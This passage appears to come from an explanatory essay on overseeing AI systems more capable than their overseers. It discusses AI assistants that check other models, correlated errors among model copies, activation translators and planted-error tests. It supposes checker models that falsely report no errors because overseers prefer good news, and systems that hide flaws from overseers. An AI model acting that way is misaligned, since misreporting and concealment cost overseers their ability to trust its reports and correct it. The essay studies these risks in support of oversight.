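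The loss of usefulness could be severe. A transit designer has to know how far people will walk and when they travel, and instructions always leave out things that everyone takes for granted. A system asked for the cheapest network that reaches every district might put the stations where nobody would use them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have solved it. Their approach suits tasks that people can specify completely, such as proving theorems, where a program can check the result and nobody has to find it convincing. Even then, somebody has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and problems reveal something about the people who wrote them.

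Companies have already chosen to train language models on enormous amounts of human writing rather than limit what the models can learn about people. Hiding an individual overseer's details from such a model is easy but probably removes only a small part of its advantage, since much of what a better modeler exploits is common to most people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that it might still make the model less sycophantic.

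### Assistants that need checking too

An overseer who can't match the system she oversees can get help from another AI system. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* includes this idea. The assistant doesn't have to be more trustworthy than the system if she can check what the assistant finds. In the payroll example, an assistant might search thousands of unusual tax cases and find one in which the program pays the wrong amount. She can then work out that case by hand, just as a weak chess player can follow a checkmate that someone else found.

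If an AI assistant checks a program and reports no errors, the overseer has no specific finding to verify. The assistant may have missed an error, or it may have learned, like the system whose work it is checking, that overseers prefer good news. The overseer then has to decide how far to trust the assistant, and adding a third system to check the assistant would raise the same question.

Using several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of errors independently, two together miss 9%. If they are copies of the same model, they may both miss the same 30%. An overseer who relies on their agreement, as the judge in Jiang and colleagues' experiment did, would then miss those errors too.

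This problem is especially acute for the translators, because each starts as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a translator may be honest even if the model isn't, because training rewards it for capturing the activations and not for making the model look good. This is plausible, but the translator may still share the model's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that activations might contain information that no model can put into words.

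Overseers can measure how often an assistant misses errors by planting some for it to find, as the researchers did with the model that put chocolate in recipes. This gives a realistic estimate only if the planted errors resemble real ones and the assistant can't tell the two apart. A weaker assistant may be less able to deceive its overseer, but it may also miss what a stronger system hides.

Companies already rely on such help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of how staff use the company's models, and includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from those models. If Claude points to a specific gap in the argument, people can check whether the gap is real, but its agreement with the assessment adds little unless they have some other reason to trust its judgment.
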